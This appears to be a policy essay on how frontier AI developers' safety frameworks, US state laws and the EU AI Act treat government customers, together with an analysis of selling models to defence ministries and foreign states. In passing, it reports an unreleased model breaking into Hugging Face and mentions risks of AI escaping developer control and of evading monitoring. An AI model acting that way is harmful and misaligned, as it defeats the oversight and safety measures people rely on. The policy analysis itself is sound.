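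Anthropic promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as today's, with exemptions for trusted users. In October 2024, when it was still designing the exemption system, it planned to judge partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their use of the model would be (Anthropic, 2026). That month's edition of the policy let Anthropic replace the usual stress tests with access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users. This exchange depends on Anthropic being able to monitor the user, so it is sensible for a university laboratory but works less well for the Pentagon, which Anthropic can't monitor.

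Anthropic's promise on disclosure is better than OpenAI's. Anthropic must reveal that it has cut something from a Risk Report, even if national security rules or a contract required the cut, and it aims to give a brief reason. But this only helps if the model has a report, and a government-only model may never get one.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's trigger for an assessment is wider. The company assesses every frontier model it plans to release externally, and reassesses an existing model after "any significant change in the deployment conditions" that makes the old assessment out of date. Removing refusals for a defence ministry looks like such a change. But the assessment covers only the three dangers OpenAI tracks, so it would show whether the ministry's version had become more useful for making a pathogen but not whether it had become more useful for grading citizens' loyalty.

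OpenAI also publishes five criteria that a danger must meet before it joins the list, so readers can test whether a new danger would qualify. One example to test is an interior ministry's use of a model to score a million residents before an election.

The danger has to be plausible, meaning that someone can trace how the model would lead to the harm, and the scenario meets that test. It has to be measurable, and a developer could measure it by running the task on invented records. It also has to be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not have caused the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. A ministry could have graded a million people in 2021, but only with many more staff and far more money, so grading them with a model is arguably net new under OpenAI's own wording.

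The scenario fails the fourth criterion, severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A country could lose its free elections without reaching either threshold. The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately or that nobody can feasibly undo it. A slow capture of the courts doesn't meet the first condition, and historians would give different answers for different countries on whether it meets the second.

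OpenAI has used the severity test this way before. In its 2025 revision, it dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Adding the loss of constitutional government to the definition of severe harm would remove the main obstacle to covering both topics. OpenAI would then also have to say how it would recognise such a loss, which is probably harder than counting deaths.

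The provision on trust needs the closest reading. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a dangerous model is safe to release: users can't get the dangerous help out of it, monitors will catch them in time, or the people with access won't use it to cause severe harm. Evidence for the last argument includes identity checks and "trusted customer relationships". A defence ministry can prove its identity better than almost any other customer, but that is little evidence that the next minister will respect the courts. The argument also only has to rule out the harms that OpenAI already tracks. A February 2025 draft of xAI's framework went further, suggesting that xAI might give the full functionality of a future model only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies.

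In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes, though OpenAI (2026) described the first as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to covering government customers than the first document does. It covers "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes", regardless of who is behind them. That would include a ruling party that used ChatGPT to flood its own voters with propaganda. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has set no severity levels for it, as it has for cyberattacks and weapons. It expects to address the risk mainly through monitoring after release, which on a classified network depends on how much OpenAI is allowed to see.

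In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had decided to replace the older framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using it on September 1 to classify its new Astra model. Anyone who relies on the table above should check which version is in force. People inside OpenAI could most easily add a sentence about government customers during the rewrite.

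### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For each of the remaining five large developers, the table gives the threats METR lists and a few words METR quotes from the framework about who or what the developer has in mind.

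| Developer | Threats covered | Who or what the developer has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors", among others |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | "Malicious use" |
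| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | "An actor seeking to develop and deploy" a weapon |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | "Malicious actors" |

None of these threats involves abuse by a government that has bought the model. METR quotes nothing from the five frameworks about special versions for governments or disclosing exceptions. This is weaker evidence than a full reading would provide, because METR was comparing other features. The versions it used also date from 2025, and developers revise these documents often. Anthropic has issued five new versions of its policy since the one METR used. A buyer or investor looking at one of the five frameworks should use the current text to answer the four questions.

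METR describes deployment safeguards as measures to prevent the "unauthorized use" of dangerous capabilities, and security measures as a way to keep a model's weights from unauthorised people. A ministry with a contract is an authorised user, which may help explain why safety frameworks so easily leave out government customers.

Some of a safety framework's tests would still be informative when the customer is a government. A test of whether a model can break into well-defended computers gives the same result whether the user is a gang or an interior ministry, and the same is true of Google DeepMind's work on manipulation. The framework stops being useful when the developer chooses safeguards, because the usual safeguard against a dangerous capability is to restrict it to people the developer trusts.

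### How much to read into the silence

Safety frameworks leave out so much that failing to cover government customers looks ordinary, and it is weak evidence that developers deliberately exempted them. In the best systematic study of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 51%.

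The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, whoever its customers are. None of the study's main findings is about government clients. The closest is that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already listed. Stelling and colleagues observe that the frameworks concentrate on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks, and set out no process for detecting new ones. A company with such a process might have identified the risk from government customers by itself.

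The scores are a poor basis for ranking developers on government sales. None of the frameworks, including the top scorer's, addressed government customers. The scores also measure only whether a commitment exists on paper, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

### What Anthropic's constitution covers

Anthropic discusses the abuse of power at length in a separate document, the new constitution it published in January 2026. The 79-page constitution describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes the central passage, under which Claude should refuse to assist "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the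 request. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

The reasoning matches what O'Keefe and colleagues wrote about officials who resist orders, and Anthropic wants Claude to be able to refuse in the same way. Under the constitution, Claude can judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power through a process widely accepted as fair, or through fraud, coercion or getting around constitutional limits. It can also consider whether courts, elections and a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a handful of things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

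Those questions would make a decent first draft of the category missing from the safety framework, but they may not apply to every model. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models", and says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. It told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

The two statements don't establish Abiri's conclusion that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that the military uses. He calls this an extraordinary admission because, in his view, the right to refuse disappears where it matters most. The phrase "wouldn't necessarily" leaves open the possibility that Claude Gov was trained on most or all of the document, and Anthropic hasn't published which passages a specialised model might lose. The constitution's stated scope includes a general-access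 Claude that a government uses through an ordinary account. Outsiders don't know whether the constitution covers Claude Gov, but a government customer or an oversight committee could ask.

Abiri's claim that the constitution played no part in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons is better supported, since Anthropic relied on its contract. Training a model to refuse can also fail in ways that contract terms don't, because the model processes one request at a time and, as with the search for tax fraud, may be unable to identify the request's purpose.

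### When the law makes a framework binding

Safety frameworks began as voluntary, but three laws now impose duties related to them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but say it is still unclear what would count as one.

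The document with legal force may not be the developer's best-known one. For OpenAI it is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a reader who checks only the Responsible Scaling Policy will miss the text that a court would look at. SB 53 mostly holds developers to what they have chosen to write. If a framework doesn't mention government customers, California has little to enforce, and a developer that adds a promise about them takes on a legal risk avoided by competitors that make no such promise.

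SB 53 does set a minimum by requiring frameworks to address "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage to property. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. This definition does not cover a ministry's use of a model to grade citizens for loyalty.

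The act then excludes from the definition, among other risks, those from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion, which has attracted some suspicion, does less than it might appear to, because most abuse of domestic checks already falls outside the definition. It matters chiefly for military and intelligence work that could kill people. The definition still covers unlawful federal activity, at least on paper, and everything done by states, cities and foreign governments. The exclusion also has an ordinary explanation, since the US Constitution gives California little power to regulate federal agencies. Its weakness is that the executive's own lawyers are the first to interpret "lawful".

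SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish to protect national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Like Anthropic's similar rule on Risk Reports, this applies only when there is a document to redact.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 was aimed at the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's SB 53. The act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like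 SB 53, it defines harm in terms of deaths and damage. A developer's lawyers should check how the amended text treats federal activity, and what happens under both state laws when they conflict with a federal contract.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. Police work does not count as national security, so if an interior ministry uses a system for both counter-espionage and ordinary policing, the act still covers the policing use. The exemption applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, while the duties on frontier developers apply to general-purpose models. A developer that sells the same model across Europe therefore keeps its duties for that model when an army also uses it. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model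 made only for an army.

Europe also has the broadest definition of the harms. The act counts foreseeable effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole as systemic risks if they arise from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. The companies in the two tables have all signed at least the code's safety chapter, except Meta, which refused. OpenAI's public framework covers only the four named risks. A European regulator could cite the code when asking why power concentration is missing.

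### Why the gap exists

The best-supported explanation is that the first frameworks left out the risk from government customers, and later frameworks and laws drew on earlier ones. METR proposed this kind of framework in 2023, and the first developer adopted one that September, when the worry was that a chatbot might teach somebody to make a pathogen. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR finds that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are still the most common threats in them. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria and that its reports parallel Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI then wrote its second framework to comply with two of those laws.

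The list also changes when something goes wrong. OpenAI decided on its rewrite after Astra approached the highest cyber threshold and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Developers are evidently willing to spend heavily to guard against a danger they have already encountered.

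But history can't explain why Anthropic's policy still doesn't address government customers. The company fought the Pentagon in public over domestic surveillance early in 2026, so it must have known about the problem when it later revised the policy. It has issued four revisions since then, which adjusted thresholds, external review and the rules on redaction, but none of the changes it lists concerns government customers. Anthropic's general explanation for what the policy leaves out is that it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, and that its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with other concerns.

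Governments are also the developers' testing partners, which makes it awkward to list them as a threat. OpenAI takes advice from the US government when it decides which risks to track, and says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks without access to classified information. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a stronger CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, as the government's main institution for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts OpenAI's plan, in which the official evaluator cannot block a release, with Anthropic's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. These examples show that developers depend on officials, but not that this dependence led them to leave government customers out of their frameworks.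 The officials who test models also work in different departments from those who buy them for intelligence work.

A third possibility is that developers doubt their right to judge a state. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that decisions about how society manages AI risks should go through "representative government", and lists cyberattacks, weapons, self-improving AI and loss of control as the risks a framework should address. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI was discussing who should write the rules for AI companies, not who should watch the government's own use of AI. A company that tells its model how to recognise illegitimate power also can't be wholly unwilling to form a view.

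Critics' first explanation for the omission is revenue, but it has the least direct evidence. The first frameworks appeared well before the Pentagon's awards of July 2025, so those contracts can't have caused the original omission. Revenue might explain why nobody has corrected it since. Yet Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than drop two restrictions, which would be odd if it were leaving this risk out of its framework to protect sales. Fear of punishment now seems a likelier motive. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer that published a threshold for abuse by its own government would expect a reaction. No document confirms this motive, but a company with that fear would be unlikely to record it.

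### The case for leaving governments out

Some of the people who write these frameworks would defend the omission. They would argue that a safety framework works because it is narrow, with thresholds that refer to things a laboratory can measure, such as whether a novice with a model gets further towards a weapon than a novice without one. A laboratory can't measure "undermining the courts" in this way, because much of the abuse depends on the user's purpose, which no test of the model will reveal. OpenAI makes a similar point when it prefers monitoring to advance testing for manipulation. The defenders would add that if a framework included a category nobody can measure, the company's safety staff would spend their time arguing about politics and the tests for pathogens would get less attention.

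Abiri, a critic of military AI, thinks its use in choosing bombing targets shouldn't depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He wants legislatures, treaties and the public to settle such questions. On that view, a developer that wrote its own definition of tyranny into a safety policy would make the problem worse, even if the definition was good. Contracts and usage policies, which both sides negotiate, are a more modest place to set limits.

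These are good arguments against copying the weapons thresholds and replacing "pathogen" with "coup", but they are less convincing as reasons for leaving the risk out of a framework entirely. The usage policy is supposed to cover the remaining risks, but a government can negotiate it away, and it comes with no tests. The objection about measurement is also weaker than it seems, since a developer can run the loyalty-grading scenario as a test.

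A developer can answer three of the four questions without judging any government, because they concern its own conduct: whether government versions go through the same assessment, whether the safeguards apply to them, and whether the public learns that an exception exists. Anthropic could settle the first by changing "publicly deployed" to "externally deployed" in its rule on Risk Reports. OpenAI's trigger already covers a substantially altered government version, so the company would only need to confirm this. The remaining question, about the list of harms, requires political judgement. A developer that isn't ready to make that judgement could put power concentration in a research category, as OpenAI does with dangers it can't yet measure, and name a person responsible for working out a test.

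## Deciding whether to supply a democratic government

A developer whose safety framework leaves out government customers still has to answer when a defence ministry asks to buy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all answered yes, and the reason they give, apart from revenue, is that democracies without the best AI would be at the mercy of autocracies that had it. They word it differently, but the argument has four steps:

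1. Powerful AI will decide which countries have the military advantage.
2. Autocracies will use it, both against other countries and against their own people.
3. Democracies are likelier than autocracies to use it well.
4. Equipping democracies with it therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to be as decisive as America's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the US-led coalition lost 292 people in that war and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thought that a safety treaty with China was fanciful and that democracies instead needed a lead long enough to let them slow down at dangerous moments.

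Later that year, Amodei proposed a similar plan, quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He had already applied the argument to sales in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which gave defending democracies as the reason Anthropic had sought military and intelligence work. He added that the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests that he was not making the argument only to win sales.

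Google removed a ban on military uses from its AI principles in February 2025. Its announcement, *Responsible AI*, said that democracies should lead in AI, guided by values such as freedom and equality. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* of July 2026 added that democratic governments need access to powerful AI to govern it. This reason doesn't depend on any foreign rival, and it supports supplying regulators and parliaments at least as strongly as it supports supplying armies.

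### How much military advantage AI brings

Aschenbrenner and Amodei are describing AI they expect to be more powerful than the models ministries buy today. Amodei thought in June that it would probably arrive if progress kept its pace for another year or two. Experts were more cautious in 2023, when a survey of 2,778 of them estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that survey and notes that estimates have shortened quickly since.

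Analysts disagree about how much the advantage would be worth. Some fear that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would cancel its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to erase any lead. In hacking, at least, the advantage already exists, and Amodei cites Mythos Preview as proof that AI models now matter strategically.

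A developer has to use the same estimate of AI's power when it weighs the military benefits of supplying a government and the danger of abuse at home. AI strong enough to decide a war would presumably also help a government overpower its own courts and opposition. A developer that expects its models to transform warfare therefore can't dismiss the risk of domestic abuse on the grounds that officials mostly use them for routine work such as drafting memos. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race to superintelligence also imply higher risks of great power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy.

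### Autocracies and the race to stay ahead of them

The critics dispute what democracies should do about autocracies' use of AI, but few doubt that autocracies will use it. China already has in Xinjiang, and Leicht observes that the leading open-source models are also the leading Chinese ones.

Rendall and colleagues think that in a race for the most powerful AI, the other side might win, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of what it builds. War becomes more likely partly because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each expect to win. They also judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States might provoke a race by rushing to win one. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the plan for a dominant coalition of democracies fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security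 interests.

Whether an agreement could end the race depends on what kind of contest it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise of restraint. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if the other did too, and races only because it doubts that the other will. Inspections and other ways of building trust could then end the race. Aschenbrenner argues that secretly breaking an agreement would be too easy and the prize too large. The difficulty of counting AI supports his view, because a government can't trust a limit it has no way to check.

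These objections apply more to rushing to build stronger models than to selling an existing one. A ministry that uses Claude for logistics adds little to an arms race. It adds more if the contract pays for new military capabilities, or if the model is used in nuclear command or another system that leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

### Whether a democracy will stay one

The claim that democracies will use AI well is the one most open to criticism. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, American governments have for decades stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes. Current Affairs calls it simplistic to divide the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points to the Trump administration's use of force abroad. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, suggests that the United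 States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

The argument requires only that democracies be better than autocracies, though, and none of these criticisms shows that they aren't. Aschenbrenner's version is the easiest to defend because it doesn't rely on democracies having better values. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and trusts democracies because they can notice and correct their mistakes. But they do this through domestic checks, which a government might use the model to weaken. Mowshowitz expects AI to weaken these checks even if nobody plots to, once governments no longer need large numbers of people to work and fight for them.

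A government can also become less democratic after the sale. Hungary joined the European Union as a democracy in 2004, and in 2022 the European Parliament declared it a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy". A ministry's contracts, connected databases and trained staff pass to the next government. A developer should therefore ask how well the country's institutions would hold up under a worse leader during the years the system is likely to be in use.

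### Defence abroad and policing at home

Even if every step of the argument holds, it only supports helping a democracy defend itself against other states, not police its own residents. Amodei accepts this distinction for fully autonomous weapons. He sees a legitimate case for using them against a foreign invader but not against Americans, and would also ban them in law enforcement.

OpenAI's principles cover both national security and law enforcement. OpenAI justifies police work separately, as protecting people from coercion, exploitation and other serious threats. This can be a good reason to take a particular contract, but it has nothing to do with China, so a developer shouldn't count defending democracies among the benefits of a police database.

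Limiting a model to one purpose is harder than limiting a weapon to one. A government can't use a missile interceptor to read citizens' email, but a model that sorts intercepted foreign messages can sort domestic ones just as well. Counterintelligence, which Amodei supports, looks for foreign spies inside the country, so even an honest programme handles residents' data. OpenAI rejects a fixed line between offence and defence because the same capability can serve either, depending on its purpose. A line between foreign and domestic use has the same problem.

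How an agency uses a model depends on which records it connects to the model, who has an account and whether anybody can inspect the logs. A developer with no say over these things has little reason to assume that a model supplied for foreign defence will continue to be used only for that.

### Weighing the two risks

A simple calculation helps to show what somebody has to believe to favour a sale. Suppose that supplying a government lowers the probability of a catastrophe from abroad, such as defeat by an autocracy, by *a*. Suppose it also raises the probability of a catastrophe at home, in which the government escapes its domestic checks, by *b*. If the harms of the two are *F* (foreign) and *D* (domestic), then

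net benefit = *aF* − *bD*

The sale does more good than harm when *a*/*b* is greater than *D*/*F*, where *a* is how much the sale reduces the risk of a foreign catastrophe, *b* is how much it increases the risk of a domestic one, and *D* and *F* are how bad the domestic and foreign catastrophes would be. If the two would be equally bad, the sale only has to reduce the foreign risk by more than it increases the domestic one.

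Suppose, using invented numbers, that both harms are set at 100. If the sale lowers the foreign risk by 0.2 percentage points, the benefit is 0.002 × 100, or 0.2. Someone who trusts the country's courts might think the sale raises the domestic risk by 0.05 points, which adds an expected harm of 0.05 and leaves a net benefit of 0.15. A more worried colleague might put the increase at 0.25 points, which gives a net harm of 0.05. They disagree only about how well the domestic checks would hold, since they agree about China, the value of the model and how bad each catastrophe would be.

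Nobody can measure *a* or *b* with any confidence, but a developer can often tell which is larger for a particular use. A tool for repairing flaws in power grid software probably lowers the foreign risk and barely affects the domestic one. A tool that searches purchased records about residents does much less against a foreign army and much more to weaken domestic checks. So it makes more sense to do the calculation for each use than once for the whole customer. If a use would speed up an arms race, the calculation also needs to include the added chance of war multiplied by the harm a war would do.

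Google requires more than a positive total. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that the benefits "have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm". A margin is sensible because the estimates are so rough. The trusting colleague estimated a benefit four times the harm, which would meet most versions of this test.

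### When a rival would sell anyway

People who favour a sale often add that refusing would achieve nothing, because the government would buy from someone else. Hassabis came close to this argument when he told Axios that capable models were now available from many sources and largely "commoditized". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes Google as saying it is proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of national security suppliers.

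Call the probability that a rival would step in *r*, and assume for now that the rival would sell an equally good model on the same terms. With probability *r*, both the good and the bad effects happen whether or not the developer sells. Its own decision therefore changes the foreign risk by only (1 − *r*)*a* and the domestic risk by only (1 − *r*)*b*, and the net benefit of selling becomes

(1 − *r*) × (*aF* − *bD*)

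If *r* is 0.9, a sale worth −0.05 becomes one worth −0.005, which is less harmful but still harmful. Multiplying by (1 − *r*) can't turn a bad sale into a good one, because (1 − *r*) is never negative. If a rival is certain to step in, the total is zero and the decision doesn't affect either risk. The claim that somebody else would sell therefore doesn't justify a sale by itself. It also weakens the patriotic case for selling just as much, because an army that a rival would supply anyway doesn't need this developer.

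The result changes when suppliers offer different terms. If *V* is the net value of the developer's own sale and *V′* is the net value of the rival's, selling makes a difference of *V* − *rV′*. The table uses *r* = 0.9 and invented values for *V* and *V′*.

| Situation | Own sale (*V*) | Rival's sale (*V′*) | Difference made by selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sale, rival offers the same terms | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
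| Harmful sale, rival offers the same terms | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Harmful sale, rival has weaker limits | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| Good sale, rival has better limits | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

A careful developer can thus have a reason to make a sale that is harmful in itself if it displaces a more harmful one. Suppliers' terms seem to differ. OpenAI claimed in February 2026 that its Pentagon agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google's April 2026 agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and lacks the restrictions that Anthropic had insisted on.

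But every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and if they all believe this, they will all sell. The buyer can also remove differences between suppliers. When the Pentagon demands the same "any lawful use" clause from all of them, they can differ only in their technical safeguards. A developer whose safeguards are no better than its rivals' then again shrinks both effects equally.

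The value of *r* also depends on what the government is buying. One factor in Google's principles is whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available technology. A general chatbot is much easier to replace than a team of engineers adapting a model to one agency's data. Replacement also takes time. The Pentagon needed months to move its classified work off Anthropic's models, even though several rivals were ready to help.

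A departing supplier can raise or lower *r*. Amodei promised to help the Pentagon make a smooth transition to another provider, so that military operations wouldn't suffer. This makes sense if the main worry is a gap in the country's defences, but it defeats much of the purpose of refusing if the main worry is that the government will abuse AI. Some people would refuse whatever the value of *r*, because they think it wrong to take part in an abuse even if someone else would do the same work.

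### Options between yes and no

A developer that can't decide whether *a* or *b* is larger may be able to change one of them.

| Option | Effect on the foreign risk | Effect on the domestic risk | Can one developer do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive uses only | Gives up part of the reduction | Adds much less | Yes |
| Equal access for legislatures and courts | Keeps the reduction | Offsets part of the increase | Partly, as they must be willing and able to use it |
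| Several suppliers | Keeps the reduction and protects against losing one supplier | Depends on whether they share good terms | No |
| Public project with allies | Could be larger, but years away | Depends on who controls it | No |

Developers already run programmes for defensive uses. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists cyber-defence partnerships with eight countries and with EU institutions, and wider access to its GPT-Rosalind model for public health and biodefence. Hassabis hopes that research can put such defences ahead of the attacks they guard against. But limiting supply to defensive uses is hard to enforce, because a model that can find security holes in a hospital's network can also find them in a newspaper's. The limit would also exclude things that a threatened democracy may badly need, such as Ukraine's drones.

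Equal access is the most attractive of the four, because it could reduce the domestic risk without weakening the country's defences. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises $5 million in training, technical support and credits to oversight bodies, and trials of tools for examining the records behind AI-assisted decisions. The oversight bodies, not OpenAI, would control the findings. The $5 million is small next to the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract. Amodei would give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government a right to AI as capable as the AI the government uses in the case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries.

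The main obstacle is secrecy, because a committee can't review records it never receives, however good its model is. Leicht wants civilian agencies and outside evaluators to stay involved, and wants Congress to pass at least a minimal law soon, since laws written in a crisis tend to give the executive more power. A developer can't make either happen, but it can offer the legislature's oversight staff the same model on the day the ministry gets it.

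A government with several suppliers doesn't depend on one company, and no single company can dictate to it. Having several suppliers also raises *r* for all of them, so each has less influence if it refuses. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its February terms to every AI company. Shared terms would stop the buyer from playing suppliers off against one another, but weak ones would also remove the reason to prefer a careful supplier.

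*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models together at heavily secured sites. Belfield thinks such a project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single state, but warns that it might take years or decades to build. Allies with a real share of control could object if one member turned the models on its own citizens. A purely national project would lack that check, and no private developer would be able to refuse the government. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project and meant to win the race to human-level AI.

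### What employees and the public think

There is little evidence of opinion on these choices, and the best-known example is a petition. In late April 2026, Google employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified military work. The Next Web reported more than 560 signatures, Fortune (2026) close to 600, and Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026) more than 600, some from senior leaders. The signers didn't want AI used "in inhumane or extremely harmful ways", and gave lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples.

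Google's parent company, Alphabet, employs more than 180,000 people, so about a third of one percent of them signed. Some of the rest may also object, since people with milder objections are less likely to sign a petition, and people who fear for their jobs may not sign even if they agree with it. Fortune contrasts this letter with the much larger employee protest over Project Maven in 2018. The numbers may have dropped because employees have come to accept military work, because the objectors have left, or because those who remain no longer expect a letter to work.

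OpenAI held listening sessions across the company while drafting its principles, but its announcement doesn't include figures on how employees' opinions were split. Representative surveys of the public on this decision are hard to find. A useful survey would cover specific uses, since the same person might welcome AI that protects the power grid and oppose AI that reads citizens' records. Respondents would answer each question twice, once about the present government and once about a government led by the party they trust least.

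## Vetting foreign governments that want models or computing power

Both the exporting country's government and the developer can block a sale to a foreign government. The exporting government uses export controls, laws that require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules for AI and issues the licences. Developers refuse sales mostly through standing rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of supported countries, and both lists leave out China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company, wherever it operates, if owners in an unsupported country hold more than half of it, arguing that Beijing can compel such companies to hand over data or help its intelligence services.

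These rules keep AI away from rival states, but they do little to protect people whose own government is the buyer. Both lists include the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, monarchies whose residents cannot vote their rulers out.

### US export rules from January 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and buyers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it also introduced controls on exporting the weights of advanced models. Companies had until May 15 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)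 told its enforcement staff to ignore the existing rule in the meantime.

For the next eighteen months BIS made policy country by country. In January 2026 it set terms for licences to sell some advanced chips to China. One condition, published in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese buyer to screen its remote users and keep out prohibited ones. BIS is evidently willing to set conditions on a foreign buyer's conduct when it cares about the result.

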